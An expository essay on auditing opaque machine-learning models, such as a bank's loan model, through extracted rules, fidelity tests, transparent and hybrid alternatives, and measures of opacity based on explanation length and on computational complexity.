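Testing unusual inputs reveals rules that extend a pattern too far. The auditor can try extreme ages, rare combinations of job and income, and cases just above and below each threshold. If the rules put a cutoff at 30,000 but the model's is at 31,500, testing applicants between the two will reveal the mismatch, though a random sample may contain few of them.

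Next, the auditor should fit the rules again to a new sample of queries. If the conditions change while fidelity stays high, several different sets of rules imitate the model about equally well, and no single condition deserves much weight. The auditor should test their own choices in the same way. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children*, which examines short rule-based instruments for treating injured children, found that it made little difference whether a coma score was used as a number or cut at different thresholds. If the bank retrains its model, the auditor has to repeat every check, because the old rules describe a model no longer in use.

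### Same outputs, different variables

Rules can pass all of these tests and still misrepresent which variables the model relies on. Bonasera and Carrizosa compared the variables in each set of extracted rules with the top 5 percent of variables in the forest, using the F1 score, which is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they share no variables. SIRUS, which had matched the forest's yes-or-no answers most closely, scored 0.57, and RuleFit, the next closest, scored 0.26. The scores are low partly because four rules with two conditions each can name at most eight variables, while the top 5 percent contains 13 in one data set, which has 268 variables. The comparison of methods for random forests also found that the closest imitation of a forest's outputs need not use the same inputs.

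Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows how a surrogate model can mislead. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. A surrogate can therefore use race to imitate a model that uses only age and criminal history, and produce the false explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations.

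An auditor who can run the model can test directly whether it uses an input by changing that input, keeping the others fixed, and seeing whether the output changes. If changing only the postal district turns an approval into a refusal, the model uses the district. If changing the district alters the output for none of 300 random applicants, the earlier calculation puts the share of applicants affected by such a change below 1 percent.

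Even rules that name relevant inputs may not describe the model's procedure. Suppose the bank's model rejects applicants when the average house price in their district is below a cutoff, while the rules reject applicants from a list of the twelve districts currently below it. The model and the rules agree on every current applicant. If the average price in one of those districts rises above the cutoff, the model will start approving its residents, but the rules will still reject them.

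If the rules and the model agreed on every possible input, including future house prices, the rules would correctly state what the model does, however it works internally. That is enough for an auditor, but an engineer who wants to repair the model also needs to know which part to change, and can't tell that from identical outputs. Müller and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that their rules show a model's true reasoning.

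### Four criteria that look inside the model

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set a stricter standard. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that has already learned from many tables. Given a new table of labelled rows, it predicts the labels of further rows without more training. Biloš and colleagues looked for a simple rule for each of three such models and called a rule faithful if it met four criteria:

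1. Its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
2. Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
3. Its decisions agree with the model's on held-out data, with a kappa of at least 0.8.
4. It survives an intervention that keeps only the parts of the model named in the rule.

The rule for the model TabPFNv2 is a weighted vote. The network's ninth layer gives each labelled row an attention weight, and the rule adds up the weights for each label. If three past applicants have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the bank refused the first and third, the vote is 70 percent for refusal. The rule for TabICLv2 averages the network's internal representations of the rows under each label, then gives a new row the label of the nearest average.

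The vote met all four criteria on 40 of 49 data sets, and the nearest-average rule did so on 43. A similar vote for the third model, Mitra, had a high enough correlation but was 4.5 points less accurate than Mitra itself. No simple rule worked for TabICLv2's numerical predictions.

The averages are less favorable to TabPFNv2. Over all 49 data sets, the vote was 5.0 points less accurate than the model, a larger gap than the gap that disqualified Mitra's rule. Even if the vote trailed by three points on each of the 40 successful data sets, it must have trailed by an average of about 14 points on the other nine.

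The interventions provide evidence that outputs alone cannot. When Biloš and colleagues made the ninth layer of TabPFNv2 give every row equal attention, accuracy fell from 87 to 49 percent, no better than always choosing the most common label. This shows that the model needs these attention weights, though later layers may still contribute when there are many possible labels. The researchers also tried each rule on the other model and found that the two models use different procedures, although they are about equally accurate. The nearest-average rule was 33 points less accurate than TabPFNv2, and the vote was 40 points less accurate than TabICLv2.

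The rules also helped predict failures. Replacing the values in a table with their ranks preserves their order but not the distances between them, which the nearest-average rule depends on. This lowered TabICLv2's accuracy by 10.1 points and Mitra's by only 0.4.

Biloš and colleagues nevertheless present their rules only as simple descriptions of each model's behavior that tests can refute, and write that the rules "are not claims about internal computation". A loan applicant couldn't use these rules either, because even a short rule like "Refuse if the weighted vote favors refusal" requires weights that only the network can supply.

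### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

An auditor needs these checks only because the model is opaque. Rudin argues that organizations should train transparent models for high-stakes decisions instead. An explanation with perfect fidelity would make the original model unnecessary, and any less faithful explanation misleads. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a user who cannot tell which ones has no reason to trust either the explanation or the model.

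The first half of the argument is convincing when the faithful rules are short. If ten rules pass every check, the bank can usually run them instead of the model. But exact rules can be too numerous to read, as with the 12,802 for a network with nine hidden units. The second half is too strong for an auditor who can query the model, because running the rules and the model on the same applicant shows whether they disagree. Their agreement is in doubt only for cases that nobody has run. Even when they agree, that doesn't prove the stated reason is right.

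Rudin's main example is a list that a program called CORELS learned from Florida court data. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these holds:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses.
- The person has more than three prior offenses.

Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. On data from one Florida county, the list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries independently, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. CORELS finds the list that minimizes the error rate plus a fixed penalty per rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1 percent of the training cases.

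*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites evidence that tools like COMPAS are no more accurate than people without expertise, so matching COMPAS is a modest achievement. But Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods predict reoffending about as well as transparent ones.

She suggests forbidding opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate transparent model exists. A weaker rule would require organizations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task, so a bank would at least have to try them.

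### What partial explanations can do

Some defenders of approximate explanations reply that an incomplete account can still expose a fault. Rudin concedes that even an explanation of an opaque model would have revealed one such fault, in a network for reading X-rays. The network had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. The stroke models support the same point, since GPT-6 Astra found nearly all of their planted flaws without an exact description of any model.

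*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that doctors can benefit from explanations that do not reproduce a model's reasoning, just as they rely on colleagues who cannot fully report how they reached a judgment. It cites a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when an AI system highlighted the parts of the X-ray that influenced it. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

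But Hatherley and colleagues also report studies in which explanations made people more likely to defer to the machine, failed to reveal a model's reliance on irrelevant patterns, or made people and machines perform worse together. Highlighted images are not rules, so this evidence doesn't settle how much a short rule list would help. It does give an auditor reason to use an approximate explanation to find possible problems to test, and to treat one that shows no problems as weak evidence that the model has none.

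Transparent models need some explaining too. *No silver bullet* points out that many of the conditions a person reads off a decision tree or rule list can be unnecessary for the decision.

Other critics of Rudin put results first. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. *Stop comparing spells* describes two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five understandable measurements and catches 75 percent of cases, while the other uses hundreds of variables and catches 85 percent. The paper argues, in part, that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the readable model. These percentages also leave out false alarms. Any model can catch more cases by raising the alarm more readily, so the comparison is fair only if both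 models have the same false alarm rate.

### How much accuracy a transparent model costs

For data in tables, choosing a transparent model often reduces accuracy only slightly. The survey on combinatorial optimization explains that a readable model may be available with no loss of accuracy, because many different models can be nearly equally accurate, which Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 on a large health survey, compared with 0.8439 for the best boosted trees and 0.8440 for a version of TabICL. The four kinds of stroke model were also about equally accurate.

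An explainable boosting machine isn't a short list of rules, though, and the performance gap is less predictable for single decision trees. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on seven data sets, using an F1 score that weights every class equally. Single trees scored between 0.015 and 0.19 below XGBoost, a standard program for boosted trees, but beat a random forest on two of the data sets. These scores may overstate how well readable rules perform, because a single tree can be too large to follow.

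Opaque models still rank highest. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 data sets in *TabArena* and found that the best results generally came from combining several tuned versions of a model. But their main ranking counts how often one model beats another. A model that always wins by a tenth of a percentage point ranks far above its rival, so the ranking does not measure how much performance a bank would lose by choosing a readable model.

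*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 transparent methods on 216 data sets and found no consistent ranking for classification, so there is no single method to try. Methods that searched for especially compact models took much longer to train. Training an opaque model first can help. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), rules extracted from a boosted ensemble predicted better than compact tree models trained directly on the data.

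The accuracy gap widens when individual inputs mean little by themselves. Bonasera and Carrizosa also extracted rules from forests that classify time series, such as heart traces and records of hand movements. Their lists averaged six rules and 74 percent accuracy over 27 data sets, compared with 84 percent for the full forests. The lists lost one percentage point on daily electricity demand and 31 on a data set of drawn symbols. No small set of rules over pixels or words performs comparably to a neural network on photographs or open-ended text. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and proposes building readable steps into networks instead of replacing them with short rule lists.

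Training a new transparent model also cannot explain decisions already made with the old model. The bank can choose a transparent model for next year's loans, but the auditor in the lawsuit still has to examine the model the bank used when it refused the plaintiff.

### Rules for some cases and an opaque model for the rest

A hybrid model uses transparent rules for the cases they cover and an opaque model for the rest. In *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019), an input that satisfies any rule for a positive answer gets that answer. If it satisfies none of those but satisfies a rule for a negative answer, it gets the negative answer. Any other input goes to the opaque model. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) points out that the same rules determine both which inputs they handle and what answers those inputs get.

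Jabbar Zare and colleagues give an example for predicting reoffending:

- If the person has no prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than five prior crimes and is aged 24 to 30, predict reoffending.
- Otherwise, if the person has one to three prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
- Otherwise, ask a random forest.

These rules are part of the model, so they have perfect fidelity on the cases they decide. Researchers call the share of cases that the rules decide the model's transparency. Some training methods start with an opaque model and then add rules. Others learn the rules first, so that the opaque model can specialize in the remaining cases.

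The overall share of cases decided by readable rules can hide which cases those are. If a bank's rules approve 80 percent of applicants and a random forest decides the rest, the model is 80 percent transparent, but no refused applicant gets a readable reason. The auditor should therefore ask for the share among refusals and within each group of applicants.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured the group differences by training hybrids with four methods on three data sets and retraining each configuration on 1,000 random resamples of its training data. In several cases, the rules made the decision for nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. With one method on the COMPAS data, African-American defendants generally got a decision from the readable rules less often than other groups. The gaps were usually largest when the rules decided between a quarter and three quarters of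 all cases.

The researchers then modified two of the methods to reject any rule list that left a gap of more than five percentage points between groups in training. This greatly reduced the gaps on new data, with little loss of accuracy and at most a few more rules. But the treatment of individuals was no less arbitrary. Whether some people got a readable rule or the forest's prediction still depended on which of many equally accurate hybrids the training happened to produce.

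## Measuring opacity by the length of the explanation

An auditor who has checked a set of rules can state what the bank's model does, but needs a measure to judge how opaque the model is or whether it is more opaque than another. One measure is the length of the shortest adequate description. "Adequate" may mean 90 percent fidelity for one purpose and 99.9 percent for another, so each model has a curve of lengths, one for each level of fidelity.

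### Two functions for one curve

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, describes this curve with two functions. Let f be the model, g an explanation that takes the same inputs and returns an output of the same kind, and E(f, g) the error of g as an imitation of f. The first function gives the least error attainable with a length of at most k:

ε_f(k) = the smallest E(f, g) among explanations g of length at most k

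The second gives the least length that keeps the error within δ:

κ_f(δ) = the smallest k for which some explanation g of length at most k has E(f, g) ≤ δ

An auditor whose report must fit on one page needs ε_f, and one who must reach 99 percent fidelity needs κ_f. The two functions contain the same information, because ε_f(k) ≤ δ exactly when k ≥ κ_f(δ). Both are non-increasing, because raising the limit on length or error never rules out an explanation that was already allowed.

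Rao allows two measures of error. Expected error is the average difference between the rules' output and the model's over a population of inputs, which for yes-or-no models is one minus the fidelity. Worst-case error is the largest difference on any input. For a yes-or-no model, it is 0 if the rules are exact and 1 otherwise, so rules that are wrong about one applicant get the same score as rules that are wrong about everyone.

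A slanted boundary gives a curve that one can work out by hand. Suppose a model has two inputs, x1 and x2, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and approves when x1 > x2. The rules may use only threshold conditions. Cut the range of x1 into m strips of equal width, and in each strip approve if x2 is below the strip's midpoint. With two strips, the rules are:

- If x2 is below 0.25, approve.
- If x1 is above 0.5 and x2 is below 0.75, approve.
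- Otherwise, refuse.

In each strip, the rules are wrong in two triangles, one on each side of the point where the slanted boundary crosses the flat one. Each triangle has two sides of length 1/(2m), so its area is 1/(8m²). There are 2m triangles, which makes the total error 1/(4m).

| Approval rules | Error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 25 | 1% |
| 250 | 0.1% |

Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes ten times as many rules, and no finite number of rules is exact. Using strips of unequal width hardly helps. The lowest possible error with m approval rules is 1/(4m + 2), so an error of 1 percent still takes 25 rules and 0.1 percent takes 250. If the rules may use weighted sums, the single rule "approve if x1 − x2 > 0" is exact.

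More inputs can make the curve much worse. Rao considers models whose score changes by at most L × r when the input moves a distance r. One can imitate such a model by cutting the input space into equal boxes and using the score at the centre of each. If L is 1 and the imitation must be within 0.1 of the model's score everywhere, this takes at most 5 boxes for one input, 64 for two, 248,832 for five and about 1.1 trillion for ten. But a model with ten inputs that ignores nine of them needs only 5 boxes, so a large number of inputs does not by itself make a model opaque.

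### The shortest program

Rao measures length by Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits in the shortest computer program that computes a function. This avoids choosing a form for the rules, because a program can use thresholds, weighted sums, loops and named intermediate results. A program for parity, for example, takes only a few lines. Switching to another programming language changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

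That fixed number is negligible for very complex functions, as Rao points out, but it may be larger than the length of an explanation that a person could read. If a translator takes 10,000 bits, Kolmogorov complexity cannot reliably rank two rule lists of 200 and 400 bits.

Most functions have no short program. Twenty yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 1,048,576 ways, and a table of a function's answers takes one bit for each combination. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 of these functions has a program at least 11 bits shorter than its table. Trained models are exceptions. The mortgage network's 12,301 weights and constants take up about 197,000 bits at 16 bits each, and its shortest program cannot be much longer than that.

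No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every function. Suppose one could. Someone could then write a second program that goes through all possible tables of answers in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one above a million bits. This program is the first one plus a few lines, so it might take 50,000 bits. It would then be a 50,000-bit program for a table that no program of a million bits or fewer can produce, which is a contradiction. (If the first program is itself longer than a million bits, a larger target gives the same result.)

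Any program that reproduces the model still gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest such program. But nobody can in general rule out a shorter one, because some shorter candidates may run for an extremely long time, and no method can always tell whether a program will ever finish.

In practice, people choose a form for the explanation and count its parts. Rao estimates that a tree with T nodes needs on the order of T × log T bits, and that a list of r rules with l conditions each needs on the order of r × l × log(r × l) bits. An auditor can also count the bits directly. Suppose the mortgage tree's designer could choose from 20 inputs, 1,000 income thresholds and 1,000 postal districts. Five bits are enough to identify an input, and ten bits are enough to identify a threshold or a district.

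- The income test takes 5 + 10 = 15 bits.
- The district test takes 5 + 12 × 10 = 125 bits, because it lists twelve districts.
- Five bits mark each of the five nodes as a test or a leaf, and three give the decisions at the leaves.

The total is 148 bits. The district test accounts for 84 percent of it, even though the district and income tests each count as one condition. Counting conditions suits a reader who can treat "a listed district" as one idea, but counting bits is fairer for an auditor who has to look up all twelve districts.

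### Plotting the curve for a real model

For a trained model, the auditor can estimate the curve by fitting surrogates of increasing size:

1. Fix the form of the rules, the unit of length and the population of inputs.
2. Fit rules to the model's outputs under a series of size limits, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 leaves.
3. Measure each set's fidelity on fresh inputs.
4. Plot fidelity against length, starting with a constant answer. If a longer set does worse than a shorter one, carry the shorter one's score forward, since the higher limit permits it too.
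5. Choose a level of fidelity and read off the length.

To compare two models, the auditor has to use the same fidelity for both. Suppose model A takes 4 leaves to reach 90 percent fidelity and 40 to reach 95 percent, while model B takes 8 leaves and 12 leaves. Model A is less opaque at 90 percent, which is enough for a reader who needs only a rough account, but more opaque at 95 percent. If the models refuse very different shares of applicants, kappa is a better vertical axis than fidelity.

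Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, measured such curves for models with thousands of inputs. They trained weighted-sum models on nine data sets, for instance to predict people's gender from the Facebook pages they had liked. They imitated each model with decision trees of depth 1 to 5, which have at most 32 rules of up to five conditions each. Fidelity generally rose with depth, but on two data sets the deeper trees were barely more faithful.

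They also fitted trees to groups of inputs. A program sorted the pages, films or words into groups, and the tree could test what share of a person's likes fell into a given group. The table shows the results for six data sets. The "constant answer" column gives the share of the more common answer, which is roughly its share of the model's outputs too.

| Data set | Inputs | Constant answer | Tree on single inputs | Tree on groups |
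|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr pictures (popularity) | 190,991 | 63.1% | 63.2% | 83.7% |
| Facebook likes (gender) | 5,357 | 67.6% | 75.1% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo films (gender) | 11,915 | 71.1% | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| MovieLens films, 6,040 users (gender) | 3,883 | 71.7% | 75.5% | 78.9% |
| Supermarket purchases (age) | 23,719 | 54.8% | 68.7% | 69.4% |
| News posts (atheism or not) | 41,356 | 95.8% | 96.4% | 96.1% |

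On the Flickr data, the tree on single inputs was no better than always answering "no". Each input applies to very few pictures, so 32 rules can't cover many pictures. Using groups of inputs raised fidelity by 20 points under the same size limit. Groups helped on eight of the nine data sets, and the average gain over all nine was six points. For news posts, a constant answer comes close to 96 percent fidelity, so a score of 96 percent there doesn't show near-perfect transparency.

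The length of these trees does not include the definitions of the groups. The Flickr inputs fell into 30 groups averaging about 6,400 inputs each, and a reader who doesn't know what a group contains cannot apply the rule. Ramon and colleagues assume that people can understand the groups from their most important members, but did not test this. Where categories made by people were available, trees that used them were less faithful than trees that used the program's groups. Their fidelity was 77.7 percent for Facebook and 71.5 percent for MovieLens, where even trees that used single films did better.

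### Choosing a network by the height of its tree

*Which neural network makes more explainable decisions?* (Zhang, Sun and Wang, 2022) proposes a measure for choosing among neural networks. According to Singapore Management University, where Sun is a professor, the method expresses a network's decisions as a decision tree and measures the tree's height. The tree for a network that decides whether to take an umbrella might need only questions about clouds and yesterday's rain. The tree for a network that approves loans is taller because it needs more questions, about income, credit rating and existing debts, so that network's decisions are harder to explain.

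A tree's height, or depth, limits the number of questions for any one decision but does not determine the number of leaves. Two networks with trees of equal height may therefore differ greatly in how much an auditor has to read.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training affects how easily a network's decisions can be explained. Retraining the networks on samples generated by the researchers' algorithms made their decisions easier to explain, but robust training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberate changes to its inputs, did not necessarily help.

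### Training a network to have a short explanation

Other researchers build the length of the explanation into training. Schaaf and colleagues describe an earlier method by Wu and colleagues, tree regularization, which penalizes a network according to the average path length of a decision tree that imitates it. Training depends on how a tiny change in each weight affects the penalty, but a tree's path length changes in jumps, so Wu and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the path length.

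Schaaf and colleagues use a penalty that they can calculate directly from the weights:

training loss = prediction error + λ₁ × (sum of the absolute weights) + λ₂ × (departure from orthogonality)

The first penalty pushes most weights towards zero, so each neuron depends on few inputs and its boundary runs nearly parallel to an axis, like a threshold condition. The second pushes the weight vectors in a layer towards right angles with each other, so that the neurons don't all test the same thing. Training with these penalties was 30 to 70 times faster than with tree regularization on the three data sets where the researchers could get both methods to work.

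The penalty made networks easier to imitate, in some cases without loss of accuracy. Fidelity rose from 81 to 92 percent for a network that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital, and from 89 to 94 percent for one that predicts survival on the Titanic. The penalty favours boundaries parallel to the axes, and it did poorly on an artificial problem with two inputs and a curved boundary, where tree regularization found much shorter trees at high accuracy.

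With stronger penalties, the trees became both shorter and more faithful. On the Adult income data, an average path of 39 tests gave 95 percent fidelity, 16 tests gave 98 percent, and 1.7 tests gave nearly 100 percent. Each figure comes from a different network, so the results are consistent with the rule that longer explanations can only be better. A strong penalty produces a simpler network, which may also predict less well.

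Retraining a network can also change its tree. In one setting on a mushroom data set, ten networks started from different random weights, and each network's tree matched it almost perfectly. Yet all ten trees gave the same answer on only 52 percent of test cases. A measurement of opacity therefore applies to one trained network.

Lal and Mithal suggest that such penalties could also shorten the rule lists from exact conversion.

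### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's shortest program would also compute the model, so the model's shortest program could not be longer.

"Simpler" here means shorter than the shortest program for the model, which may be much smaller than the file on the bank's computer. A forest of 500 identical trees, for example, has a short exact explanation, and the theorem does not rule one out for a large neural network. It also sets no minimum error rate for short explanations. Suppose the bank's model follows the three-rule mortgage tree but reverses the decision for 1,000 people picked at random from a register of a million. Listing the exceptions takes about 11,400 bits. The tree alone takes 148 bits and matches the model's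 decision for 99.9 percent of the people on the register. It is an excellent summary for most purposes, but it is useless to the 1,000 people whose decisions it gets wrong.

For some models, every short explanation is inaccurate. If coin tosses determine a model's answers for all 1,048,576 combinations of twenty yes-or-no inputs, counting the possible programs shows that almost certainly none shorter than 180,000 bits matches the model on even 75 percent of inputs. But a program could store 60 percent of the answers, use the more common answer among the rest for every other input, and be correct at least 80 percent of the time. Rao's much stronger claim, that any program noticeably shorter than the whole table has at least 25 percent error, therefore cannot be right.

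Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, relate the length of an explanation to how well a system performs. Their theorem covers systems with random outputs, such as language models. Let x be an input and y an output that the task calls for, and let Q(y | x) be the probability that the system gives y. Perplexity is 1 / Q(y | x), so a system that performs well has a low perplexity. Let e be a completely faithful explanation of the system's behaviour on x, meaning a text from which a fixed program can calculate the probability of every output as precisely as anyone likes. Then

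−log Q(y | x) + b|e| + 2 log(b|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

The first term is the logarithm of the perplexity. |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and b is the number of bits per character, which is 7 for plain English text. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y, and c is a constant that does not depend on the system, the input or the output.

The proof builds a program for y out of the explanation. Someone who has the explanation can calculate the system's probabilities, and a standard coding method then encodes y in about −log Q(y | x) bits. The explanation, this code and a fixed decoder together make a program that turns x into y, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program.

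If a system's task is to print one particular sequence of a million random digits and it does so perfectly, its log perplexity is zero. A completely faithful explanation must contain about 3.3 million bits, the information in the digits. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, does not reflect this, because the task has only one possible output and therefore zero entropy.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things cannot all be true at once: the environment is complex, the model performs well, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. They advise giving up complete faithfulness in most applications and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete.

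This advice is too broad for models that make simple decisions. C(y | x) can never be much larger than the length of y, because a program can just print y. For a single yes-or-no decision it is at most a bit plus a constant, so the inequality puts no useful limit on the explanation of one refused loan. The inequality matters for long outputs, such as essays and images, or for thousands of loan decisions treated as a single output. Even then, nobody can calculate the complexity of the environment, and Suzuki and Wang only hypothesize that no short program could write text as well as large language models do.

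Neither theorem limits how good a partial explanation can be. Suzuki and Wang leave incomplete faithfulness to future work, and Rao's theorem shows only that a simpler explanation must give at least one wrong answer, which is compatible with any error above zero. Rao also claims that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, interpretable explanations and negligible error. The theorem does not establish this, since an error of 0.1 percent is negligible for many purposes. A regulator can avoid demanding the impossible by stating the fidelity it requires and the inputs on which it will test the explanation.

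### How the form and the extractor affect the result

The form of the rules can reverse the ranking of two models by opacity. Suppose a second model has one input and approves applicants in five separate ranges of that input. With threshold conditions, this model takes five rules, and the model with the slanted boundary takes 25 to reach 99 percent fidelity. If the rules can use weighted sums, the second model still takes five, but the slanted one takes only one. If the auditor can choose the form, they should measure both models in more than one form. If one model has the shorter explanation in every form tested, the ranking is fairly safe.

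A poor extraction method also makes a model look more opaque than it is. Every set of rules the auditor finds gives an upper limit on the shortest length, which may be far lower. Greedy programs can miss a short exact tree, and even the exact born-again trees shrank by more than half when the algorithm minimized leaves instead of depth. Running several extraction methods and keeping the best result at each length reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

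Lower limits are harder to get, but for exact rules with threshold conditions, an auditor can sometimes find one by running the model. The auditor picks two approved applicants and checks applicants whose value on each input lies between theirs. If the model refuses any of them, no correct rule can cover both approved applicants, because a rule made of threshold conditions that covers both also covers everyone between them. If the auditor finds 40 approved applicants and every pair has a refused applicant between them, the approvals take at least 40 rules. If the best list found has 45, the extraction method added at most five unnecessary rules. This argument does not work for approximate rules, which may cover a few refused applicants by mistake.

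### Whether people understand shorter rules

An explanation can be too long for a person to read. Suzuki and Wang calculate that someone who read English day and night at 238 words per minute would take in about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, reading the weights of a language model with a billion 16-bit weights, which is small by current standards, would take four years. The record for memorizing pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

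A short explanation can still be hard to understand. The bin-packing program c14 has only a few lines, but the experts who studied it needed experiments to find out what it did. A short explanation can also disappoint its reader even when it is complete. Schaaf and colleagues show a tree for the mushroom data that tests only whether the mushroom has no odour, and say that one can hardly draw meaningful conclusions about the model from it. They prefer a tree with an average path of 6.1 tests, which shows how several features combine. But if the one-test tree closely matches its network, an auditor can learn nearly everything about the network's decisions from it, though a reader interested in mushrooms would learn little.

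Experiments with people support length as a rough measure of opacity. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Dylan Slack, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of decision trees, weighted-sum models and small neural networks. People made more mistakes when an answer required more operations.

What makes an explanation longer also affects how quickly people can use it. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Isaac Lage and colleagues tested sets of rules on 900 people in six experiments. They varied the size of the rule set, the number of newly defined concepts and how often the same terms appeared. New concepts slowed people down the most, and repeated terms had much less effect. Shortening rules by naming intermediate results may therefore make them slower to use, because each definition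 is another idea for the reader to keep in mind.

Layout also affects how easily people understand a model, even when the content is the same. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans et al., 2011) compared decision tables, trees and lists of rules. People answered questions faster, more accurately and more confidently with the tables, a difference that counting rules or conditions would not have predicted.

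Being able to follow a model is also different from being able to judge it. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), ran experiments with 3,800 people, most of them about models that predicted apartment prices from two or eight inputs. Seeing how a two-input model worked helped people predict its outputs. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. The models were weighted sums, so this result may not apply to if-then rules.

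The bank's auditor can give the rules to people like those who will use them, ask them to predict the model's decisions for new applicants, and record how often they are right and how long they take. If the rules match the model's decisions 95 percent of the time but readers using them do so only 80 percent of the time, much of the model is still opaque to those readers, however short the rules are.

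## Measuring opacity by the cost of computing a reason

A computer can search for the reason behind one refusal without anyone reading the whole model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses the difficulty of this search as a second measure of opacity. On this measure, neural networks are more opaque than decision trees if the same question about a single decision takes fundamentally more computation to answer for a network than for a tree.

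### Questions about one decision

A model with three voters approves an applicant when at least two vote "yes". For one applicant, the first two vote "yes" and the third votes "no", so the model approves.

- A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. The first two votes are a sufficient reason, because the third cannot change the result. The first and third are not, because the model would refuse if the second voter switched to "no".
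- A smallest sufficient reason has as few values as possible. All three votes together are also a sufficient reason, but two are enough and one is not.
- The smallest change is the fewest inputs that someone must alter to get a different output. Here it is one, since the model refuses if the first voter switches.

If all three had voted "yes", each pair of votes would be a smallest sufficient reason, and reversing the decision would take two switches.

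Barceló and colleagues also ask how many of the possible inputs get an approval when only some values are fixed. If only the first vote is fixed as "yes", three of the four combinations of the other two votes lead to approval.

A sufficient reason can show that changing a particular input would not have changed the decision. If income and debt are a sufficient reason for a refusal, an applicant with the same income and debt would have been refused in any postal district.

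### P, NP, coNP and the level above

Three voters have only eight combinations of votes, and a computer can try them all. A hundred yes-or-no inputs have about 10^30, so the computer needs a method that avoids trying every one. Computer scientists classify problems by whether such a method exists:

- P contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube.
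- NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Can three changes or fewer reverse this refusal?" is in NP, because the evidence is an altered application that the model approves.
- coNP contains the problems where every "no" has such evidence. "Is this set a sufficient reason?" is in coNP, because one applicant with the same values and a different output proves that it isn't.
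- The level above both is called Σ₂ᵖ. "Is there a sufficient reason with at most three values?" belongs here. Someone can propose three values, but checking that they are sufficient is itself a coNP problem.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Most researchers believe that P differs from NP and that Σ₂ᵖ is harder still, though nobody has proved either. If they are right, no polynomial-time method solves every case of a problem that is complete for NP, coNP or Σ₂ᵖ. #P is a class of counting problems, and researchers believe its complete problems are even harder.

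### Trees, linear models and networks

Barceló and colleagues answered the four questions for decision trees, linear models (a single weighted-sum condition) and ReLU networks, all with yes-or-no inputs:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
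| What is the smallest change? | P | P | NP-complete |
| How many inputs get an approval? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a linear model, sorting the inputs by weight answers two of the questions. Suppose a model approves when 5A + 3B + 2C + D is at least 6, and an applicant has all four properties, for a total of 11. Removing A leaves 6, which is still an approval, but removing both A and B leaves 3, so the smallest change that reverses the decision involves two properties. A alone guarantees only 5 points, but A and B together guarantee 8, so the smallest sufficient reason also has two properties.

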